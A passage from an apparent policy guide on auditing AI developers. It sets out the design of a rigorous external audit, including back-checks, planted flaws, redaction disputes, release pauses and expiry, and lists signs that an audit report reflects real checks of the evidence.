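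6. Judgments: At least three reviewers write down their estimates separately, along with what would change their minds. The report includes all the estimates.
7. Back-checks: A second team repeats a random tenth of the checks. The oversight body plants flaws and publishes the share that the auditor found.
8. Redactions: The developer can ask for redactions only in categories fixed beforehand. An outsider who has read the full report rules on disputes within 30 days.
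9. Response: The developer answers every finding publicly within 60 days, and the auditor tests the fixes. A serious finding goes to the board and the regulator at once and pauses any related release for two weeks while a second team checks it.
10. Expiry: The conclusion lapses after six months, or earlier if the model, safeguards, thresholds or internal uses change significantly.

The deep access and the second team are the most expensive parts. A small developer whose models are far from the frontier could reasonably do without the embedded staff, but random sampling, a public response and an expiry date cost little for a developer of any size.

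### Signs that an audit touched facts

Readers of an audit report usually can't check the evidence themselves, but they can look for signs that somebody did:

- The report identifies the exact version of the model that the auditor tested and explains how the auditor knew it was the one in use.
- It separates what the auditor did from what the developer told it. "We re-ran 400 trials" is evidence of a check, while "management confirmed that testing was complete" is not.
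- It explains who chose the sample and when the developer learned of the choice.
- Some of its figures differ slightly from the developer's. Because re-runs rarely match exactly, perfect agreement throughout suggests that the auditor copied them.
- It lists refused requests, important redactions and questions the auditor couldn't answer.
- It names a result that would have led to the opposite conclusion.
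- It gives the auditor's own error rate, from planted flaws or back-checks.
- It follows up the last audit's findings and says which fixes the auditor tested.

An auditor could imitate several of these signs through clever writing. The hardest to fake are those that someone else can contradict, such as a catch rate from an oversight body or the name of the team that repeated the tests. If a report has none of those, a reader can ask for one transcript or log entry that changed the auditor's mind. An auditor who examined the evidence closely should be able to describe one, even if the details must stay confidential.
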